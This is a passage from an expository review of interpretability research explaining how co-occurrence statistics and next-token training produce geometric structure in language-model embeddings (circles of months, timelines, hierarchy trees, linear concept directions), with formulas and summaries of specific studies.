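These patterns are waves measured at four points. The circle's two axes are a cosine and a sine that each complete one cycle per year, and the ripple completes two cycles.

The same holds for any number of words spaced evenly around a loop. Let C(d) be the value of M* for two words d steps apart, and multiply the matrix by the wave cos(kj), where j is a word's position. The words d steps ahead of j and d steps behind it have the same weight, C(d), and their values on the wave add up to

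cos(k(j + d)) + cos(k(j − d)) = 2 cos(kd) cos(kj).

Every pair of neighbours therefore contributes a multiple of the original wave, so the wave is an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue is

λ(k) = sum of C(d) cos(kd) over all steps d around the loop.

This sum is the Fourier transform of C, which measures how much of each frequency C contains. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, so together they form a circle. For N words, the embedding of the word at position x is

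w(x) = √(2/N) ( √λ_1 cos k_1x, √λ_1 sin k_1x, √λ_2 cos k_2x, √λ_2 sin k_2x, … ).

Which circle is largest depends on how association falls with distance, a function known as the kernel. On Wikipedia, the associations between months and between years both fall roughly exponentially:

C(Δx) = exp(−|Δx| / σ).

Here positions run from −1 to 1, and the width σ sets how far the association reaches. For months, Karkada and colleagues add up one exponential for every lap around the calendar, because a "January" near "April" may be the last one or the next one. With many words, the amplitude of the nth wave is then

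a_n = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²) ), with k_n = πn.

Slow waves have the largest amplitudes. If σ is 0.5, which corresponds to three months, the second circle has 56% of the first one's radius and the third has 39%. A plot of the top two components therefore shows a plain circle, and adding the third component shows the ripple. Karkada and colleagues also treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, and the embeddings of all 365 dates traced closed curves of the predicted form.

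### Timelines and maps

Years do not wrap around, so the earliest and latest years in a set have neighbours on only one side, and waves with a whole number of cycles are no longer eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues solved this case exactly for the exponential kernel. The components are still waves, but sines and cosines alternate, and each has its own frequency and amplitude. The sine frequencies satisfy tan k = −σk, and the cosines follow a similar rule. If σ is 0.5, the first solution for the sines is k ≈ 2.29, so the first sine component goes through about 0.73 of a cycle between the first year and the last. The amplitude formula stays the same.

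The first component rises through most of the period, and the second separates the middle years from the earliest and latest ones. Plotted against each other, they form an open horseshoe instead of a circle. The Wikipedia embeddings for 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars because the large number of articles about those years breaks the symmetry.

The names of US states correspond to positions in two dimensions. The states are unevenly spaced, so the eigenvectors have no neat formula, but a computer can find them from a matrix whose entries depend only on the distances between the states' centres. The top eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, like long waves.

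Waves also explain why a linear probe can read a year or a latitude. Plotted against position, the coordinate itself is a straight ramp, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a ramp. A probe that receives only the top r components has to do without the faster waves. The squared error from leaving out the nth wave shrinks as 1/n², so the total error from all waves beyond the Rth shrinks as 1/R. In D dimensions, the number of waves up to that frequency grows as R^D, which gives

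squared error ∝ r^(−1/D).

Halving the probe's error takes twice as many components on a timeline and four times as many on a map. On a line with many words, the error with r components is at most about 1.22/(r − 1) of the variance, so eleven components are enough for an R² of 0.88 on the words used to fit the probe.

Karkada and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 2020, fitting each probe to 60 randomly chosen years and repeating this 100 times. The error on the fitted years fell at the predicted rate, even though the proof assumes positions that wrap around, which years don't. The error on the remaining years jumped when the number of components reached 60, because a probe with as many weights as examples can fit them perfectly and still generalise badly. A penalty on large weights removed the jump.

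### How good is the match?

The kernel width for months and years comes from the corpus. Karkada and colleagues calculated M* for every pair of months, fitted the exponential to these values, and did the same for years after shifting the values by a constant. The map is a weaker test because they set its two parameters by eye, though they report that the predicted patterns hardly depend on these values.

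The comparison with "word embeddings" is also limited, because these embeddings come from factorising M* directly rather than from running word2vec. The match therefore shows only that real text is symmetric enough for the formulas to work. Earlier work on word2vec showed that training leads to such embeddings.

Karkada and colleagues took vectors from the large language model Gemma 2 2B after giving it prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months formed a loop and the years an open curve, and the top components for states varied slowly across the map. EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns a whole text into one vector, gave similar maps. But for both models, the evidence is a visual comparison of plots, with no score for the fit. Even for word embeddings, the formulas usually get the overall size of the shape wrong, because they assume that M* has no negative eigenvalues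 and the real matrix has many. The frequencies and relative amplitudes appear to be right.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the match for months in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They used a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia and separated the month "May" from the verb "may". The average association between months at each distance predicted the associations for individual pairs with an R² of 0.87. After they rotated the predicted circles to line up with the embeddings, the average cosine similarity across the top four components was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months' names. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the first circle, where perfect symmetry would give 30.

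The researchers also prove more generally that any symmetry in the statistics determines the building blocks of the embeddings. In Bach's chorales, for example, chord statistics barely change if every chord moves up by the same interval, or if a mirror operation swaps major and minor chords. The theory therefore predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords, and the embeddings matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98. ChordBERT, a transformer for chord sequences, showed a similar match of 0.91, but this is weaker evidence that embeddings can be predicted from data, because they calculated that prediction from the model's own vectors.

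For stars and other objects in the night sky, the symmetry is rotation in three dimensions. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that Mistral Large 2 places 38 such objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues derive the sphere from co-occurrence. They also recovered a rough version of it from four old astronomy books, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 between the recovered and true positions.

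The theory doesn't explain some other features of a language model's vectors. A word embedding for "may" mixes the month with the verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the components. Gemma's vector for "May" is distorted in the same way when the model processes the word alone, but the distortion fades in later layers if the prompt makes clear that the word is a month. Gemma also splits years into single digits, and its vectors for years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, are more similar than co-occurrence counts for whole years would predict.

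### Removing the links between months

The circle can form without information about how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues took the M* matrix for 25,000 Wikipedia words and set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as though months co-occurred exactly as often as chance would predict. They then calculated 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the deleted values.

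The information survives in the months' associations with other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often near "August". In a smaller test, the researchers kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with no direct links between months, and still recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. The error shrank as they added more words, and it shrank faster with seasonal words than with random ones. Because they had picked the seasonal words by comparing them with the month embeddings, this test shows that such words are enough to restore the circle, but it doesn't show how they are spread through the vocabulary.

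A latent variable, the time of year t, explains both the symmetry and its resilience. Suppose each seasonal word i has a peak time t_i, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(t_i − t_j)],

where K measures how much the two words' seasonal peaks overlap. The association depends only on the time between the peaks, so translation symmetry is now a consequence of the model and no longer an assumption. As with analogies, the eigenvalues grow with the number of words involved, so deleting the 144 entries that link months to each other makes little difference in a large vocabulary.

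This works only because the embeddings have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, so they keep just the strongest patterns, including the seasonal ones. Embeddings with enough dimensions to reproduce every entry would also reproduce the zeros. Karkada and colleagues also combined the seasonal model with Korchinski and colleagues' yes-or-no attributes and found that the two occupy separate dimensions, so a set of embeddings can contain both circles and parallelograms.

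### The same statistics, different shapes

The shape depends on more than the statistics. A network often has to encode more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. This is called superposition. Reading out one feature then also picks up some of the others, which is called interference. The standard account, from work on toy models in 2022, mostly considers rare, unrelated features. Interference between them is noise, so the network does best by keeping overlaps small and filtering out the remaining interference with a nonlinear step.

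Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied what happens when features are correlated, as words are. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in each chunk of Wikipedia text. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a shorter vector of m numbers and reconstructs it. The reconstruction of word i is

ReLU( |w_i|² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i ).

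In this formula, f_i is 1 if the word appears and 0 otherwise, w_i is the word's direction, b_i is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The sum over all other words j is the interference. "December" often appears in the same chunk as "Christmas", so overlap between their directions helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". If a chunk contains all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancel and do not produce a false "Christmas". Interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test chunks that contained the word.

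With m = 1,000, the months formed a circle that reflected their correlations. A separate experiment used twelve artificial features correlated like months, and the arrangement changed with the size of the compressed vector:

| Size of the compressed vector | Arrangement of the twelve features |
|---|---|
| Below 6 | A circle, as in the data's top principal components |
| 6 to 10 | Pairs pointing in opposite directions, with the ReLU removing the interference |
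| 12 | Twelve directions at right angles, with no circle |

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, has the opposite effect. Giving each of d features its own direction of length one requires squared weights totalling about d. Sharing the m strongest patterns in the data requires only m, so the penalty favours shared patterns. In the Wikipedia networks, clusters of related words were distinct at m = 200 and weaker at m = 800, but weight decay restored them. Different words also lose their structure at different values of m. As m grew, the months moved towards right angles to one another while the Roman numerals I to X still had an ordered arrangement.

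The contrast with word2vec comes from what each network has to reproduce. Word2vec is trained to make the dot product of two words' vectors match their association, so extra dimensions do not by themselves remove the circle. An autoencoder has to recover each word separately, and with enough dimensions it can do this without using the correlations. Predicting a new model's representations therefore requires considering its size and training penalty as well as its text. Prieto and colleagues did find a circle of months in a small transformer trained to list the words it had processed so far, but that task is far from ordinary language modelling.

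Some tasks produce such shapes without any correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one US city to another, using each pair only once so that no cities were correlated. A probe on its city embeddings recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network learned coordinates because the task required them. A map inside a language model could come from co-occurrence, from the demands of prediction, or from both.

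### Between the points

Modell and colleagues explain the shapes by starting from the concept instead of the corpus. They treat a feature as a set of possible values with distances between them, such as dates around a year, and call its image inside the model a representation manifold. They assume that the values correspond continuously and one-to-one to directions in the model, and that the cosine similarity between the representations of nearby values depends only on the distance between those values. Lengths along the manifold are then proportional to distances in the concept, even if the manifold bends through many dimensions.

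Modell and colleagues reduced an OpenAI text-embedding model's vectors for dates to a few dimensions and found that distances along the loop they form had a correlation of 0.97 with distances on the calendar. Years in GPT-2 were in nearly perfect order, but recent ones were further apart. Distances between years matched well, with a correlation of 0.99, once the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), counting back from GPT-2's release. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. They chose the formula after finding the uneven spacing, so it describes the data rather than predicting it. The uneven spacing also means that years lack exact translation symmetry, under which equal gaps in time produce equal distances between vectors.

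A smooth curve through the vectors for the seven days of the week includes points between the days, but these may not represent anything in the model. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the vector for a day in steps around the circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's later computation hardly changed while the vector was near a day, then changed quickly as the vector moved toward the next, as though the model had seven separate states.

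They also tested whether the gaps between weekdays on the circle encode the time of day, as Engels and colleagues' results had suggested. Naming a clock time moved the weekday's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but steering along the difference between late and early times shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The vectors from real web text also gathered in seven clusters. None of this conflicts with the Fourier theory, which predicts where the vectors for existing words lie and does not cover the space between them.

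A circle also doesn't show how the model calculates with months. Engels and colleagues' results suggested that models answer questions such as "what day is five days after Friday?" by rotating the circle. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" with the same base-10 addition it uses for ordinary numbers, even though it represents the months on a circle. There is better evidence that models use the curve of years. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) found a curve for the release dates of songs, films and books in Llama 2-7b, and could influence which release year the model gave by moving representations along the curve.

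### From circles to trees

Many words have a place in a hierarchy: owls are a kind of bird, and birds are a kind of animal. WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings, records these links. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured the distance between two words as the number of links separating them. On average, the association between words falls roughly exponentially with this distance. In their organism example, they use the fitted kernel

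f(distance) = 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × distance).

Just as shifting all the months by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged, swapping the two branches below any word in a regular tree leaves the distances between words unchanged. Each of the tree's eigenvectors therefore either has the same value for all words at the same level or contrasts the two branches below one particular word.

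An example is a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. "Flower" and "tree" are two links apart, so the contrast between them has an eigenvalue of f(0) − f(2), or about 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80. The contrast between "bird" and "fish" has the same eigenvalue. The contrast between the plant and animal branches involves six words, and the associations within each branch raise its eigenvalue to 2.71. The embeddings therefore separate plants from animals before they separate flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart prove that broad splits come before finer ones in any regular binary tree whose associations depend only on distance.

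They tested this on many 15-word trees from WordNet. The top components aligned with the predicted ones far better than they did after shuffling the words, both for embeddings calculated from Wikipedia-style counts and for Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. The Gemma comparison is quantitative rather than visual, but it covers only the model's output vectors and words with an unambiguous place in the hierarchy.

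Park and colleagues had already described this geometry in 2025, when they found that the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from "animal" to "bird", is nearly at right angles to the general concept's vector. They attributed the right angles to their usefulness, since they would let a model change a bird into a fish without affecting whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart's calculated embeddings also have these near-right angles, although nothing in the calculation rewards that kind of control. The right angles alone are therefore not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies, though a model might still use them.

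## Why are many concepts encoded as directions?

Many concepts are contrasts, such as English or French, singular or plural, and king or queen, rather than positions on a calendar, map or tree. Researchers often find that a language model encodes such a contrast as a single direction in its representation space. For example, moving the vector for "king" along the gender direction changes the gender but keeps the royal meaning. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode concepts in this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

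The parallelograms in word embeddings are an early example, and word counts largely explain them. But a table of word counts has no row for a whole sentence, so the directions in a transformer's sentence representations need a different explanation.

### Several hypotheses under one name

In the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent all the features they use as directions, and in the weak form they represent some of them this way. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, but the weak form allows exceptions.

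Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, developed a causal form, which starts from pairs of words or texts that differ in a single concept. It has three parts:

| Part | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace | The difference vectors of all pairs are parallel | The step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen" |
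| Measurement | A linear probe can read the concept | A probe gives the log-odds that a text is French |
| Intervention | Adding a vector changes the concept in the output | After "He is the", adding a male-to-female vector favours "queen" over "king" |

A model can meet one requirement without the others. For example, *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a probe may separate two classes even if no consistent direction leads from one to the other.

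Probes and difference vectors are also different mathematical objects. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) considers multiplying every representation by an invertible matrix A. A difference vector v then becomes Av, but a probe w must become A^(−T)w, the inverse transpose of A times w, to give the same readings. Converting a probe into a steering vector therefore requires an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

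Next-token training does not supply that rule. In the final layer, the probability of token y after context x is

p(y | x) ∝ exp( λ(x) · γ(y) ),

where λ(x) is the final residual stream vector and γ(y) is the token's unembedding vector. Only the dot products matter. Suppose the direction for gender is (1, 0) and the direction for language is (1, 1), so the angle between them is 45 degrees. A context vector of (2, 3) has dot products of 2 and 5 with them. Another model could have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), at right angles, and the context vector (2, 5). The dot products are again 2 and 5. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule: multiplying all unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix A and all context vectors by A^(−T) leaves every probability unchanged.

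Park and colleagues choose an inner product based on meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if one can change without the other, as gender and language can. Their causal inner product makes the directions of any two such concepts orthogonal. With this inner product, one vector can serve as the difference between paired words, as a probe and as a steering vector. In Llama 2, they found such directions for gender, translation and the relation between countries and capitals, but not for the relation between parts and wholes.

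The training data may determine which concepts are linear, even though it doesn't determine the angles. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes a 2024 theorem about models that assign identical probabilities to text. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds in all of these models or in none.

### Hidden concepts behind the next token

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) explain the directions with latent variables. They assume that a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female, underlies both the context and the next token. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. The settled concepts determine the probabilities of the open ones, and the values of all the concepts together determine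 the next token.

Their first theorem concerns the contexts that leave a concept open. From the formula for p(y | x), the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are

log [ p(queen | x) / p(king | x) ] = λ(x) · ( γ(queen) − γ(king) ).

Suppose 40% of all gendered words are female, and that the odds are the same in every context that leaves gender open. The log-odds are then log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, for "queen" against "king" and also for "woman" against "man". Subtracting one equation from the other gives

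λ(x) · [ (γ(queen) − γ(king)) − (γ(woman) − γ(man)) ] = 0.

This holds for every such context, so the two difference vectors are identical within the space that these contexts span. Ethayarajh and colleagues' proof for word analogies works the same way, but uses neighbouring words instead of whole contexts.

The condition holds if all concepts are independent, but in real text they rarely are. For example, "The nurse is a" and "The plumber is a" both leave gender open, but with different odds. The theorem also implies little if male and female words are equally common, because the log-odds are then zero and it implies only that the difference vectors are zero in this space. Any difference between "queen" and "king" must then come from contexts that determine gender, which the theorem excludes because they would require the logarithm of zero.

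### Impossible continuations

The second part of the theory covers those contexts. Let a be the vector of a context that settles the gender as female and b the vector of one that settles it as male. Let v be the difference γ(queen) − γ(king). "King" should have zero probability after the female context and "queen" zero probability after the male one. A softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the dot products further apart. Jiang and colleagues simplify this part of the loss to

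e^(−v · a) + e^(v · b).

Many directions of v make both terms small, but gradient descent on a loss of this kind is known to converge to the maximum-margin direction. For a v of fixed length, this direction maximizes the smaller of v · a and −v · b.

For example, if a = (1, 1), b = (−1, 1) and v starts at (1, 0.5), the margins are 1.5 and 0.5. The male context has the smaller margin, so it influences the next step more. That step adds a multiple of 0.22a − 0.61b = (0.83, −0.38) to v. The first coordinate grows and the second shrinks, so v turns towards (1, 0). If the difference between "woman" and "man" starts at (1, −0.5), it turns towards (1, 0) from the other side. All pairs that differ in gender have the same two contexts, so their difference vectors become parallel in the limit.

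When training also updates the context vectors, the difference a − b ends up pointing in the same direction if the vectors start out orthogonal and equal in length. A steering vector calculated from pairs of contexts should therefore also influence which word the model chooses next.

Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with three to seven concepts and randomly drawn dependencies and probabilities. Difference vectors for the same concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97, both among tokens and among contexts. In Llama 2, they compared the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences with 27 directions calculated from word pairs. The difference was most similar to the related translation directions, but the similarities were well below those in the simulations.

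The proofs simplify language a great deal. They assume that concepts are binary, that each combination of concepts has its own token, and that training can freely adjust each context's vector, as though the network looked it up in a table. The gradient-descent theorems cover only contexts that determine a single concept, and they isolate one part of the loss. The formula with λ(x) and γ(y) describes only the final layer, so the theorems do not apply to the middle layers, where researchers do much of their probing and steering.

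### A table of what follows what

Impossible continuations are also central to a theory that starts from the text instead of from assumed concepts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, record which tokens ever follow each context. A small version of such a table, for sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is the oak", might look like this:

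| The organism that … is the | oak | tulip | dog | shark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows roots | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| moves about | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| has four legs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has fins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Next, subtract from each row its own average, and apply the singular value decomposition. This splits the table into patterns, each of which pairs a direction for tokens with a direction for contexts. There are two patterns here. The stronger one, with a singular value of 1.58, separates plants from animals, and the other, with a value of 1, separates "dog" from "shark". Multiplying each token's value on a pattern by the square root of the singular value gives the predicted vectors:

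| Token | Plant or animal | Dog or shark |
|---|---|---|
| oak | 0.63 | 0 |
| tulip | 0.63 | 0 |
| dog | −0.63 | 0.71 |
| shark | −0.63 | −0.71 |

"Oak" and "tulip" have the same vector because they follow exactly the same contexts.

The table ignores how often each token follows a context, for the same reason that impossible continuations dominate in Jiang and colleagues' theory. Matching the frequencies of possible tokens requires only finite differences between scores, but pushing a token's probability towards zero requires a difference that grows without limit. After long training, these growing differences mostly determine the directions of the vectors. In a finite corpus, however, some zeros in the table only mean that a possible continuation never appeared.

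The theory also predicts the order in which a model learns patterns. Under a plain squared loss, the time a model takes to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to the pattern's singular value, so the model in the example learns the split between plants and animals in about 63% of the time it takes to learn the split between "dog" and "shark". A two-layer transformer trained with the usual loss on a similar set of sentences about organisms could tell animals from plants by its twentieth pass through the data. It learned distinctions such as living in water between passes 40 and 200.

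On real text, single patterns often have no clear meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built tables with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from children's stories and from Wikipedia. Recognisable groups appeared only when they sorted words by their signs on the top five to seven patterns together. One combination of signs picked out past-tense verbs, and others picked out months or proper names. The directions derived mathematically are therefore not necessarily concepts people would name.

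The proof also requires at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whereas real models have far fewer. Building the table for a full corpus would take too much computation, so the researchers looked for groups in GPT-2's own vectors. They found such groups, but did not predict them from the model's training text.

### Representations as log-probabilities

A context often makes a concept likely without settling it. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derive how a representation encodes such degrees of confidence. Let c be a complete setting of all the latent concepts. If the context x and the next token y are related only through c, Bayes' rule gives

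log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y).

The left side equals λ(x) · γ(y) minus a term that is the same for every token. Averaging the right side over the concept settings that go with token y turns this into a linear equation for λ(x). Each token provides one equation, and a varied enough set of tokens determines the whole vector:

λ(x) ≈ A [ log p(c | x) ] + b.

The brackets hold a list of log-probabilities, one for each setting of the concepts, and A and b are the same for every context. The approximation is good if the context and the next token together nearly determine the concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" does not reveal the ruler's gender, but adding "queen" does. Further conditions limit how much the concept probabilities can differ from one token to another.

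The formula connects the parts of the causal form. If two contexts differ only in one binary concept, their representations differ by A times a change in log-probabilities, which is a vector with a fixed direction. Adding that vector to another representation has the same effect as making the concept more probable, and a linear probe can undo the multiplication by A to recover the concept's probability.

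Liu and colleagues compared difference vectors and probe weights for 27 concepts in several model families, including Llama 2, Pythia and DeepSeek-R1. Each concept's difference vector matched the probe for that concept much better than the other 26 probes, as the theory predicts. But they used the same pairs to compute the difference vectors and fit the probes, so some agreement was likely whether or not the theory is right.

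A list of all concept settings is impractically long, with about a million entries for 20 binary concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with the log-probabilities of the individual concepts, which takes only 40 entries. This requires assuming that the context alone nearly determines every concept, which excludes cases like the unknown ruler. If there are more concepts than dimensions, many different sets of log-probabilities would produce the same representation, so the method also assumes that only a few concepts are active at a time.

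These theorems give the form of a representation but not its content. To calculate λ(x) before training, a researcher would need to know which concepts underlie the text and how probable each one is in a given context.

### How parallel do the differences become?

In Jiang and colleagues' proof, difference vectors become perfectly parallel after unlimited training. In real networks, their alignment often rises and then falls, without becoming perfect. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) worked out mathematically how a simple linear network with two binary concepts, shape and colour, changes throughout training.

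They measure alignment as the cosine similarity α between two difference vectors, one from a red circle to a red square and one from a blue circle to a blue square. The vectors differ only if shape and colour interact, so that the effect of shape depends on the colour. If S is the part that both vectors share and I is the interaction, then one vector is proportional to S + I and the other to S − I. When S and I are orthogonal,

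α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |I|² / |S|².

Both the inputs and the training targets have their own value of ν. At the end of training, the hidden layer's alignment is

α = (1 − √(ν_input ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_input ν_target)).

If ν is 0.5 for the inputs and 0.08 for the targets, the square root of their product is 0.2 and the final alignment is 0.67. The alignment is perfect if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction. In ordinary classification, researchers can choose labels with no interaction, but the targets in next-token prediction are samples from a distribution and may well have some interaction.

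The data determines this final alignment, but alignment during training also depends on the network's initial weights. When the product of the two ν values is below 1, alignment can rise above its final value and then fall, and it peaks higher if the initial weights are smaller. If they are very small, alignment stays close to perfect for so long that training may stop before it declines. The alignment measured in a finished model may therefore differ from the final value implied by the data.

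The exact solution assumes symmetric data and an output layer that is always at its optimum. Yang and colleagues extended parts of it to networks with nonlinear steps and proved that two common kinds of nonlinearity can weaken positive alignment but never strengthen it. To test this, they removed the nonlinear step from one block of Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, just before the point where they measured its vectors. Alignment improved for all 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish. Probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of them, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

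### Frequency thresholds for facts

Models may not have enough evidence to arrange rare words in this way. Wang (2026) proves in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* that accurate prediction makes the distance between two tokens' vectors reflect how differently the tokens are distributed over contexts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The margin of error is √(ε/p), where ε is the model's average prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer token. If ε is 0.0001, the margin is 0.1 when the rarer token makes up 1% of the text. When it makes up 0.01%, the margin is 1, which covers the whole scale, so the theorem does not constrain the distance.

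*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) looks for an effect of frequency in real models. It uses 25 factual relations from an existing dataset, such as country and capital or person and mother. It excludes one relation about landmarks because 74% of the answers were Antarctica. The full set contains 10,488 different subjects and objects.

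For each relation, they tested whether a single linear map could stand in for the model's own computation. When the model processes "Miles Davis plays the", it has a vector s for Miles Davis in a middle layer and produces a vector o in the final layer, from which it predicts "trumpet". The linear map is

o ≈ W s + b.

The researchers calculated W and b from eight examples by averaging how o responds to small changes in s. They then used the map to edit the subject's vector so that the model would name another musician's instrument, such as the guitar. The relation's causality score is the share of edits that succeed. This linearity differs from that of a concept direction because a whole matrix connects the subjects to their objects.

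The models were OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and the older GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. OLMo's developers published its training data in the original order. The researchers searched about 2 trillion tokens of this data and counted every training sequence that contained both the subject and the object of a fact, which took about a day on 900 processors. For GPT-J, they had to rely on counts of whole documents.

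The causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and objects appeared together. Its correlation was 0.66 with the frequency of subjects alone and 0.59 with that of objects alone. Above a certain average number of co-occurrences per fact, the mean causality score exceeded 0.9:

| Model | Co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | About 4,000 |

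Merullo and colleagues also tested copies of the OLMo models saved at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. At 41 billion tokens, relations that had already passed the threshold usually had high scores. This suggests that the number of exposures matters more than the length of training.

Models can also recall facts without such a map. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. By contrast, an early copy of a model had a causality score of 65% for foods and their countries of origin but answered only 42% of the questions correctly. By the end of training, causality scores and accuracy were within 11 percentage points of each other on average.

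A developer could use these thresholds to predict which relations a new model will encode linearly, but the evidence is correlational because nobody retrained a model after adding or removing mentions of chosen facts. Common relations may also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how many possible answers they have or how many different sentences express them. The comparison between sizes uses three models, two of which had related training data, and GPT-J differs from OLMo in corpus and design as well as size. Merullo and colleagues say three models are too few to draw conclusions about scale.

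### From the representation back to the data

Merullo and colleagues also used the correlation to estimate how often a term such as "The Beatles" appeared in the training data. They trained a regression model on measures of how well the linear map worked for each term. On relations left out of the fitting, about 70% of its estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count. Estimates based only on the language model's accuracy and the probability it gave the right answer fell within that range about 30 percentage points less often.

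They then fitted the regression on one model and applied it to another, as one might do for a model whose training data is secret. The table shows how often the estimated frequency of an object was within a factor of ten:

| Information used | Fitted on OLMo-7B, tested on GPT-J | Fitted on GPT-J, tested on OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the linear map | 65% | 49% |
| Answer probabilities and accuracy | 42% | 41% |
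| Average frequency only | 31% | 41% |

The method worked much better from OLMo to GPT-J than the other way round. It also did little better than guessing the average when estimating how often a subject and object appeared together, the quantity most closely related to the causality score.

The regression can indicate roughly how common a kind of fact was, but its estimates for individual names are unreliable. It gave 59 occurrences for Will Smith's mother, Caroline Bright, close to the true 48. But for Princess Diana, who appeared 27,094 times, it gave 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and only 131 when it was Prince Harry.

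### Circles, chance and testable claims

The rings of weekdays and months are counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, because no single direction can encode a position on a circle. Lee and colleagues list others, including three language models that represent numbers on a spiral and a recurrent network that encodes token positions in concentric layers.

Yao and colleagues reply that a linear feature need not be one-dimensional. A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, and multiplying the vectors by an invertible matrix still leaves them in a plane. A circle is therefore consistent with a broader version of the hypothesis. But any finite set of vectors lies in some subspace, so this version is informative only if we specify how few dimensions are enough.

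Another objection is that orthogonality between concepts may be weak evidence for the theory, because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. In 4,000 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 0.016. Park and colleagues treated orthogonality between separable concepts as evidence for their theory, and Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality in both papers appears almost everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect it. Whitening, which rescales vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, can strengthen the effect, and the causal inner product relies on such a rescaling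 in practice. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, too, the directions of different concepts were nearly orthogonal whether or not the concepts depended on each other.

This objection does not affect the evidence from parallel differences. Chance makes unrelated vectors orthogonal, so it cannot explain why the step from "king" to "queen" has a high cosine similarity with the step from "man" to "woman".

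The most general criticism is that the weak form is too vague to test, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of the "some features" it covers. Lee and colleagues argue that to make a testable claim, researchers have to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset, and set a maximum error for the linear readout. Researchers should also state whether the model uses the feature or merely encodes it.

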